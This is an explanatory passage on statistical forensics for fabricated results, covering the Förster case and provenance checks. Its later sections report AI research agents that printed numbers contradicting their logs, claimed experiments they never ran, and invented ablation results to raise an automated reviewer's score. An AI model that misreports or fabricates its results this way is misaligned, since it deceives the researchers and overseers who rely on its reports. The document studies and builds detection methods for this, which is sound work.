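Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, explains how a misconduct committee should use the likelihood ratio. The committee first decides on the prior odds of fabrication, meaning the odds before it sees the evidence, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds.

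Suppose that 1% of 10,000 published results are fabricated, and that a test flags 16% of the fabricated results and 5% of the genuine ones. The 16% is the share that Barnett's method caught among simulated trials with copied results.

| | Fabricated | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 84 | 9,405 |

Only 16 of the 511 flagged results, about 3%, are fabricated. The likelihood ratio is 16/5, or 3.2, so a flag roughly triples the probability of fabrication. Taking a 5% false-alarm rate to mean that a flagged result is 95% likely to be fabricated overstates the probability about thirtyfold.

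The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Crone and Green cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct at least once, and another review in which journals had retracted 0.8 of every 10,000 psychology articles for misconduct. With the same test, a flagged result would have a 6% chance of being fabricated if we used the first figure, and a 0.03% chance if we used the second. Neither figure measures how often benchmark scores are fabricated. The first is a share of scientists rather than results, and the second excludes fabrication that nobody has discovered.

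The false-alarm rate matters as much. The low-variance test flagged four of the twelve SWE-bench configurations at the 5% level, although nobody doubts those scores. The next table shows what happens if a third of honest results fail the test. Its last two rows use ten runs and fabricated scores with half the scatter that the bound predicts.

| Assumptions | Fabricated results flagged | Honest results flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flagged results that are fabricated |
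|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, correct null model | 16% | 5% | 3.2 | 3% |
| Weak test, SWE-bench false alarms | 16% | 33% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Ten runs, correct null model | 85% | 5% | 17 | 15% |
| Ten runs, SWE-bench false alarms | 85% | 33% | 2.6 | 2.5% |

In the second row, a flag makes fabrication less likely, because honest results fail the test twice as often as invented ones. In the last row, the wrong null model reduces the likelihood ratio from 17 to 2.6. The false-alarm rate of four out of twelve is a rough estimate, and the true rate for similar configurations could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Even at 10%, the ten-run likelihood ratio would be only about half what the analyst believes.

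### The Förster case

In 2012, a colleague at the University of Amsterdam reported unlikely patterns in three papers by the social psychologist Jens Förster. One, written with Markus Denzler, describes twelve experiments on creative and analytic thinking. Each compares a control group with people led to focus on the whole of something and people led to focus on its details. In all twelve, the control group's average was almost exactly halfway between the averages of the other two groups.

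The first experiment had averages of 2.47, 3.04 and 3.68, with 20 people in each group. The control group's average, 3.04, was 0.035 below the midpoint of the other two, 3.075. Even if the true averages lay on a straight line, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.22. A gap of 0.035 or less would occur about 12% of the time, which is unremarkable for one experiment. But across all twelve experiments, the typical gap was only about 16% of the size expected by chance.

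In *Fake-Data Colada*, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014) simulated Förster's paper 100,000 times. They assumed that the true control average was exactly halfway between the outer groups, which favoured Förster. On average, the reported control averages missed the halfway point by 2.3% of the distance between the outer groups, and no simulated paper came that close. The size of the effect, measured by the F-statistic, also varied less across experiments than in any simulation. The two measures were uncorrelated in the simulations, so the second adds separate evidence.

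Nelson and Simonsohn also considered innocent explanations. According to Replication Index's *How Power Analysis Could Have Prevented the Sad Story of Dr. Förster* (2015), Förster wrote in an email that he had run several studies and reported only the best. Choosing studies with three well-separated groups favors those whose control average is near the middle, which could produce some excess linearity. But when Nelson and Simonsohn kept only the simulated papers in which all twelve experiments were significant, the results hardly changed. They also argue that the experiments were too alike in design, measures and sample size to allow selective reporting.

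The Dutch national board for research integrity called the conclusion that someone had manipulated the data "unavoidable", according to the translated extracts in Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites “unavoidable” conclusion of data manipulation* (2014). Besides the statistics, the board cited the lack of raw data files and of a convincing account of how Förster had collected and processed the data. One of its experts noted that the linear pattern disappeared within subsets such as men and women, and took this as a sign of deliberate intervention in the whole data set. That point is weak, because a pattern that arose by chance in the full groups would probably disappear in subsets too.

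In a reply published by Retraction Watch (2014), Förster denied manipulating data and said that Denzler had played no part in collecting or analysing it. He had thrown away old questionnaires when he moved to a smaller office, but their contents were already in his data files. He argued that the results were unlikely but possible, that nobody could say who had manipulated the data or how, and that the burden of proof lay with the accuser.

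"Unlikely but possible" is a weak defence if the null model is right. Suppose honest work would produce a pattern six times in 100 million, and only one fabricator in 1,000 would produce it. The likelihood ratio is then about 16,000, which raises a 1% prior probability of fabrication to 99%. But the calculation can mislead if the null model is wrong. The pooled multinomial bound is the wrong model for the twelve SWE-bench configurations, and it gave their combined scatter a probability of about two in a million. With the other assumptions unchanged, that would put the probability of fabrication at 83%.

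### Klaassen's evidential value and its critics

Chris Klaassen, a statistician at the same university, turned the linearity argument into a likelihood ratio for each experiment. His model treats the three group averages as independent if the work was honest. If the results were fabricated, it allows the averages to be correlated in ways that keep the control average closer to the midpoint. Nobody knows what correlations a fabricator would create, so he uses those that make the reported averages most probable. He calls the resulting ratio the evidential value, V.

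Let z be the control group's miss divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. If z is between −1 and 1, V is at most

e^((z² − 1)/2) / |z|,

and otherwise it is 1. In Förster and Denzler's first experiment, z is 0.157 and V is 3.9. All twelve experiments had a V above 2, compared with only three of 21 experiments from other papers in the field. Klaassen calculates that an honest experiment has about a 25% chance of reaching 2, so the chance that all twelve would do so is about 6 in 100 million.

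V can never be less than 1, so no result can count in an author's favour. Klaassen defends this by arguing that good science in one experiment can't make up for bad science in another. He also writes that the values of independent experiments in a paper can be multiplied. The product can therefore never fall as experiments are added, whereas an ordinary likelihood ratio would lower it whenever the evidence favoured honesty. Multiplying the values for the 21 comparison experiments gives about 4,400, enough to turn a 1% prior probability of fabrication into 98%.

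In 2015, Klaassen and two other statisticians examined more of Förster's papers for the university. They found strong statistical evidence of "low veracity" in eight papers, unclear evidence in three and none in four, as Retraction Watch reported. They sorted the papers by how many experiments in each had a V of at least 6, instead of by the product. The university then asked journals to retract the eight papers and consider retracting the three with unclear evidence.

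Two of Förster's co-authors, Liberman and Denzler (2015), objected in *Response to a Report Published by the University of Amsterdam* that, by the statisticians' own figures, honest papers had a 5% to 8% chance of being rated "strong". For one paper with 17 values of V, having at least two reach 6 was enough for an "unclear" rating, and the chance of that was 40%. They also applied the method to a replication study with public data and materials that had failed to find the effect being tested, and it too would have been rated "unclear".

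Their other main argument is that honest experiments can break the assumption of independence. Suppose four experimenters each test five people from every group, and people score higher with some experimenters than with others. These differences increase the scatter within each group but affect all the group averages equally. An analyst who uses the scatter within groups to predict the differences between averages will overestimate those differences. Shared benchmark items affect AI models' scores in the same way.

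The university's statisticians replied that such practices could not explain dependence as strong as they had found. A rough calculation supports the statisticians for the paper with twelve experiments, which Liberman and Denzler left out of their response because the journal had already retracted it. If each experimenter tested equal numbers from every group, differences between experimenters would have to account for about 94% of the variance within groups before the linearity stopped being significant at the 5% level. That is implausible because people tested by the same experimenter still differ a great deal. On a benchmark, however, differences between items routinely account for half of the variance or more.

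Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, accepts that excessive linearity can reveal dependence but rejects V as a measure of it. A single experiment gives only one miss to estimate the scatter from, so its V is unreliable. The threshold of 6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which he considers high for accusing a colleague. He proposes summing z² across a paper's experiments and comparing the total with a chi-square distribution, much as Fisher did for Mendel.

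| Paper | Category in the 2015 investigation | Matuschek's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Förster and Denzler, 2012 | Strong | 7 in a billion |
| Förster, 2009 | Strong | 8 in 10 million |
| Förster, 2011 | Strong | 9 in 10 million |
| Förster, Liberman and Shapira, 2009 | Strong | 0.25 |
| Förster, Liberman and Kuschel, 2008 | Unclear | 0.81 |
| Denzler, Förster and Liberman, 2009 | Unclear | 0.93 |

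Both methods flag the first three papers, which are the ones in the original complaint. The methods differ on the fourth, where two of the nine experiments are very linear and the rest vary normally. Under Klaassen's approach, those two are a warning about the whole paper, while under Matuschek's they are the kind of result that a series of honest experiments will sometimes include. Matuschek also stresses that even clear dependence doesn't show that anyone manipulated the data.

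Förster agreed to retract two more papers in a settlement with the German Society for Psychology (Retraction Watch, *Psychologist Jens Forster settles case by agreeing to 2 retractions*, 2015). But the American Psychological Association refused to retract two others that the university wanted withdrawn (Retraction Watch, *Publisher won’t retract two papers, despite university’s request*, 2017).

### Many entries and many possible tests

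If someone applies a forensic test at the 5% level to 200 leaderboard entries, about ten honest entries will fail even if the null model is perfect. At the SWE-bench false-alarm rate, about 66 would fail. If two of the 200 entries (1%) are fabricated, a test with 16% power will probably miss both.

The standard remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below 0.00025. This makes false alarms rare, but it also lowers the chance of catching ten invented scores with half the expected scatter from 85% to about 5%. A stricter threshold also doesn't correct the null model. If honest runs have half the variance given by the bound, as in Wang's simple model, about 0.4% of them will still fail, 16 times the nominal rate.

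Running many tests on one table also makes a false alarm more likely. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* lists several last-digit tests for election results, including the digits' average, the gap between the most and least common digits, and the number of 0s and 5s. Each detects a different anomaly. If an analyst ran ten independent tests at the 5% level, a table of genuine results would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Tests on the same digits overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

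The problem is harder to see when the analyst looks at the data first and then runs only one test. If someone notices many 4s and calculates how unlikely that is, they have implicitly considered the other nine digits too, and any other pattern that might have stood out. Choices about which data to include have a similar effect. For another paper that Förster wrote with Liberman, Matuschek obtained p-values of 0.0006, 0.015 and 0.03, depending on whether he reordered, kept or excluded conditions for which the researchers had predicted no particular order.

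A later investigation shows how much the choice of test can matter. *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses* (Koopman, Oort and Klaassen, 2017) examined four theses that Förster had supervised. The rules from 2015 flagged none of them. One paper's results looked odd, so the investigators calculated the probability that the two smallest misses in a set of five experiments would be as small as reported. For one of the paper's four sets of measurements, that probability was about 0.002.

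Multiplying by four to allow for the four sets gives 0.007, which is still low but doesn't account for choosing a new statistic after the first had shown nothing unusual. The new statistic also shows nothing unusual in Mendel's pea data. Koopman and colleagues applied it to 23 of his chi-square values and got a probability of 0.36, whereas Fisher's total gave 7 in 100,000. The new statistic tests only the two results closest to theory, so it can't detect that Mendel's are slightly too close almost everywhere.

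In the thesis case, the investigators also had processed data to examine. Participants' ratings showed that letters meant to be interchangeable were not. Koopman and colleagues concluded that the data did not match the design described in the paper, and suspected processing mistakes. This evidence is more informative than the 0.002 because it shows a specific conflict between the data and the described experiment. Koopman and colleagues added that Förster's co-authors should not be blamed, since the data had been collected under his responsibility.

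### Fabricators who know the tests

A test's power depends on how people fabricate data. Someone who knows that reviewers look for low scatter or uneven digits can add plausible noise, just as the chatbot's fake eye trials passed most checks when it was given detailed instructions. The chance of flagging fabricated data then falls towards the false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The ratio can fall below 1 if the null model overestimates scatter, as the bound does, because a fabricator who adds that much scatter will be flagged less often than an honest evaluator.

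Passing a weak test is therefore poor evidence of honesty. If a test has 16% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a pass lowers the probability of fabrication only from 1% to 0.9%. Keeping the tests secret might preserve some of their power, but outsiders could not check the assumptions behind them, and an accused person could not challenge those assumptions.

### Screening and proof

Even a weak test can help someone decide which records to check. Suppose a leaderboard's organisers have time to check the records behind ten entries. If they choose at random and 1% of entries are fabricated, they can expect to find 0.1 fabricated entries. Choosing from entries flagged by a test with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 raises this to 0.3, and a ratio of 17 raises it to 1.5. The calculation takes almost no effort, and the organisers may also find honest mistakes that need correcting.

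Several weak tests can together provide stronger evidence. Three independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.2, would raise a 1% prior probability to about 25%. But the flags must come from different kinds of evidence. If all three tests assume that items are equally hard, and that assumption is wrong, it could trigger all three flags.

The main argument against screening is that nearly everyone it flags is innocent, and suspicion harms them. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) charged the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari with falsifying data behind a paper in the journal *Cell*, relying partly on a statistical analysis. In *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582 (1996)*, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board ruled that ORI had failed to prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it had not shown them to be more likely true than false. The dispute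 was by then ten years old, according to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996).

Colleagues also come under suspicion. Liberman and Denzler write that the university officially told them about its investigation only after the statisticians had submitted their report, and never asked them for data files or details of how the studies were run. The philosopher Deborah Mayo wrote in *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity* (Error Statistics, 2015) that statisticians should vet new methods thoroughly before using them to accuse authors, especially methods that can't clear anyone.

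These arguments conflict less if a flag leads only to a private request for records. An honest evaluator who has kept the logs can answer quickly, so a false alarm does little harm. A retraction request or a public list of suspicious entries needs much stronger evidence, because most people named on the basis of a flag alone would have done nothing wrong.

The low-variance test with the pooled bound is hard to justify even for screening. At the SWE-bench false-alarm rate, its flags could be less useful than choosing entries at random. Its errors would fall mainly on careful evaluators, because anyone who honestly reports ten runs risks being flagged, while the test can't be applied to a single published score.

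## Tracing reported numbers to logs and rerunning the benchmark

Low-variance and last-digit tests are meant to detect fabricated numbers. In papers written by AI agents, a more common fault seems to be reporting a number that the agent measured in a different experiment from the one the paper describes. Finding such errors requires a provenance check, which traces a reported number to the run that produced it.

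### What false numbers look like

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine AI agents on fifteen open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Each agent submitted a paper, code and logs for every problem, making 135 submissions in total. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, inspected each one four times.

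Only 21 of the 135 met every integrity condition. Of the 114 that failed, 90 had code that did not match the paper, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Only two contained hard-coded results, meaning values typed into a program and presented as if the program had computed them.

The pass rate depends on which model grades the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of them under the same rules, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

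Some failures came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but its launch script ran them at only one. The agent then checked for missing runs against the script's list, so it found all 41 listed runs complete and overlooked the four it had never scheduled.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or other figures that weren't results. Among the other 211, the labellers could trace 158 to the right result and 53 to none. But 47 of those 53 did appear somewhere in the agent's files, attached to a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims in these papers, the share of unsupported numbers that were misattributed was 81%. Some examples:

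- An agent reported an error of 0.045 for its new method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different run.
- A score of 0.9992 credited to the new method belonged to the baseline.
- An average over three seeds was really the result from one seed.
- A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line in a log recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

The six numbers with no source weren't necessarily invented. An agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or quoted it from an earlier paper.

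Agents sometimes invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that tries to improve on a published method and then writes a paper about it. When an automated reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method), the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data wasn't enough to stop this. Giving it well-organised results helped more, but the finished papers still described minor experiments that the system had never run.

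A reviewer who sees only the text can't reliably detect this. The volunteers who reviewed papers for *FARS* also had the code, logs and raw outputs. They described contradictions within a paper in 37 of their 282 reviews and fabricated results in 21. In 124 reviews, they described at least one integrity problem, although many of these problems were weaknesses in experimental design that the reviewers didn't treat as violations.

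### Why misattributed scores pass the forensic tests

Misattributed scores come from real runs, so their digits and scatter need not be unusual. If an agent copies the baseline's five run scores into the row for its new method, the low-variance and last-digit tests give the same results for that row as for the baseline's.

GRIM has the same weakness when both methods ran on the same benchmark. It also can't detect a single run presented as an average of three, because solving 361 of 500 items gives 72.2%, and so does solving 1,083 of 1,500. The arithmetic checks could catch a score copied from a benchmark of a different size, or a mean from one run printed beside a standard deviation from three.

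In the samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, a check that only searched the agent's files for the reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of the values they had deliberately made wrong by adding seven units in the last decimal place.

The search fails because result files contain so many numbers. Suppose an agent's files hold m unrelated percentages, spread evenly between 0 and 100. The chance that an invented percentage with one decimal place matches at least one of them is about

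1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^m.

A wrong number has about a 10% chance of matching one of 100 stored values, and an 86% chance with 2,000. An agent that saves every intermediate result therefore makes a false match more likely.

### Matching a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a reported number with the labels on each matching value. One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker certified the number because a result file held 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the checker didn't certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

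The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, each made by shifting the reported number up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place. It certifies the number only if the wording matches well enough and no decoy scores as high. This is a forensic test whose null hypothesis is that the reported value fits its context no better than nearby values. With ten decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

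The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the human labellers had traced 78 of those 85 (92%) to the right source. But they had also traced 80 of the 126 results it didn't certify, so treating every uncertified number as false would be wrong most of the time. Some of those 80 were in sentences crowded with numbers, which weakened the match in wording. For others, a log line or a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the true source.

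A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable results, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two methods work better together. Among the results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues hadn't used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

The checker also found differences that the judge had missed. Across 99 submissions, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, even though 99% of Opus 5.5's values appeared somewhere in its files. The judge had given both agents high integrity scores, possibly because it examined only a few headline numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that confirming this explanation would take more hand-labelled claims.

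A reported number can be misleading even if it can be traced to a log. In InnovationEval, agents picked runs for their high scores, and those runs would have passed a provenance check because they were real.

### A recipe for every number

The search for a source is unnecessary if the writer records it. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, require a writing agent to attach a recipe to each number, consisting of a few lines of code that calculate the value from raw data. A program reruns the recipe and applies three rules:

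1. The result must round to the printed number.
2. The recipe must read at least one data file, and every file it reads must be unchanged since a snapshot taken before the writing session. An agent therefore can't create a file to support a number it has already written.
3. The recipe can't contain the printed number or round the result itself.

In one illustration, an agent writes an accuracy of 84.8%, the recipe returns 81.8421, and the program tells the agent to correct the text.

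Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers to find out when this check should run. About 70% of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review. In the table, a turn is one step of the agent's work.

| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Tool the agent could choose to use | 2.96 | 6.6 |
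| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 after the session | 0.12 | 14.0, plus the auditor's |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Number filled in from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

The optional tool made almost no difference, but all three automatic versions removed every planted error. Automatic feedback was just as effective when Nguyen and Bagci told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. With the optional tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one error in seven and Opus 5.5 left none. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test those two models without the tool, so it's unclear whether it helped them.

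Each planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, so the automatic check was certain to notice it. The experiment tested whether the agent would then fix the error, so the zeros in the table don't show that the check catches every kind of error. Better evidence on detection comes from 122 numbers that agents had added to other papers. Members of the research team recomputed these by hand and found 16 errors. The recipes caught 14 of them, and a search for stored values caught three. The recipes also flagged 27 correct numbers, though the sample deliberately included many flagged ones.

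Both of the missed errors had recipes that calculated the wrong quantity. In one, an agent reported 14 data series and its recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the right count was 12. A misattributed benchmark score could pass in the same way if its recipe opened the baseline's results. A person reading the recipe would at least see which file it used.

Ordinary review is a poor substitute for these checks. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers to contradict the rest of the text. More than 90% of reviews by language models quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

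### What item-level logs add

The raw data behind a benchmark score are the marks on individual items. A useful log has one row for each attempt, with the item, the run, the mark, the exact model version and the settings. Without such a log, readers may not be able to explain even a public change to a score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, archived copies of its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. A run identifier beside each figure would have shown whether the model, the grading or only the text had changed.

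With the marks, a reader can recompute the mean and any ± figure exactly and replace the pooled bound with the expected scatter from the pass@2 formula.

Counts of how often a model solved each item are enough for some of this. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@k from the number of successes, c, in ten attempts at each task. The chance that k attempts chosen from the ten all failed is

C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k),

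where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model solved a task three times in ten, this gives 21/252, or 8%, for k = 5, so the task contributes 92% to pass@5. The same counts give the mean score and the expected scatter. But they don't show which successes belonged to which run, so a reader also needs the separate marks to recompute the observed standard deviation or find a duplicated run.

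A reader with logs from several models can calculate how strongly their results covary. Suppose two models each attempt the same 500 items once. The first solves 350 and the second solves 340, including 300 that both solve. The covariance per item is the share that both solve minus the product of their scores, or 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.124. Treating the items as a sample, the standard error of the difference between the scores is 1.9 points. A reader who had only the two totals and assumed independence would get 2.9 points.

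Agents often fail to keep these records. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, although the instructions listed what each agent had to provide.

A complete log can also be fabricated. Someone could assign each item a success probability and simulate every mark. Copying the item difficulties from a real model would produce believable covariances.

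The model's full answers are harder to fake because a reader can grade them again. On a coding benchmark, a reader can check whether the saved programs pass the tests, which usually takes much less compute than rerunning the agent. But regrading doesn't show whether a fabricator submitted answers from a stronger model or left out the runs that went badly.

Records that the evaluator can't easily change later give better protection. In the radioactivity case described earlier, investigators had tapes printed by the counter as well as the researcher's notebook. The FARS system saved each task's outputs to version control as soon as the task finished, and its developers streamed the whole run publicly. Dated copies make it hard to alter results to suit the final paper, but they don't prove that the original results were genuine.

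### Rerunning the benchmark

A rerun avoids most of these problems because it produces new evidence, which doesn't depend on how cleverly someone chose digits or simulated a log. But honest scores also vary between runs, so whoever reruns the benchmark has to distinguish a fabricated score from an honest one that differs by chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and δ is the true difference, both in percentage points, the number of runs per agent is approximately

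n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

The table gives their results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their SWE-bench data.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. Their experiments used an average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt, so nine runs of 500 tasks would use about 1.9 billion tokens, and 36 runs would use about 7.7 billion.

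The fixed items that undermine the low-variance test help here, because less scatter means fewer runs are needed to detect a difference. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, with its standard deviation of 1.1 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about five runs per agent, compared with the 19 the bound would suggest.

When checking a published score, however, the analyst can't add runs to the original evaluation. If the published figure is a mean of A runs and the analyst does B more, the smallest difference that the comparison will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8σ√(1/A + 1/B). With σ at 1.5 points, this gives:

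| Runs behind the published score | 1 rerun | 3 reruns | 10 reruns | Unlimited reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 4.9 points | 4.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 4.9 points | 3.4 points | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

If the published score comes from a single run, even unlimited reruns will often miss an exaggeration of less than about four points. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance is typically just 2.3 points above the mean here, so reruns usually won't reveal that an evaluator has published the best run as a typical one.

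A large gap between a reported score and a rerun is easier to detect but may have an innocent cause. Simon Willison reproduced a chart by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran the open model gpt-oss-120B 32 times on AIME 2025 through each of 11 hosting services. The median score was 93.3% on eight of them, 90.0% on Parasail, 83.3% on Google Vertex and 80.0% on Amazon. The difference between the highest and lowest medians is four problems on this 30-problem test. Someone who tested the model only through Amazon might have accused an honest evaluator of exaggerating. Two other services, Groq and Azure, had scored lower in an earlier version of the chart.

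Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that similar differences can enter at every stage of an evaluation, which makes any two scores hard to compare. A fair rerun therefore uses the original items, prompts, settings, grader and model version. If the scores disagree, the analyst changes these one at a time.

Reruns can also be routine instead of a response to suspicion. Epoch AI applies the same check to every developer by comparing the GPQA Diamond scores they report with its own standardised runs, which it uses to estimate each model's accuracy and how much that accuracy varies.

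### The Reflection 70B dispute

In September 2024, the startup founder Matt Shumer released Reflection 70B and promoted it as the world's best open-source model. Other people could test it because its weights were public. Artificial Analysis found that it scored the same as Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and well below the newer Llama 3.1 70B, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024).

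Shumer said that something had gone wrong when the weights were uploaded, and that the company's internal version performed better. Artificial Analysis then tested a version through a private connection and got results that were impressive but below the original claims. This test was weaker evidence than the first because outsiders couldn't inspect the model being tested.

In October, Shumer acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance*, 2024). Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data, published a post-mortem with new results and reported a bug in the original evaluation code.

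Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, pointed out that at least four had changed in Chaudhary's own data. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* also reports a Reddit user's objection that Chaudhary had had a month in which he could have trained a new model to support his account.

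The reruns settled the dispute over the scores, since Shumer accepted that the model fell short of them. But they couldn't show whether the original numbers came from a bug, the wrong model or deliberate deception. Determining the cause would have required the original logs and a dated fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the weight files that changes if the files do.
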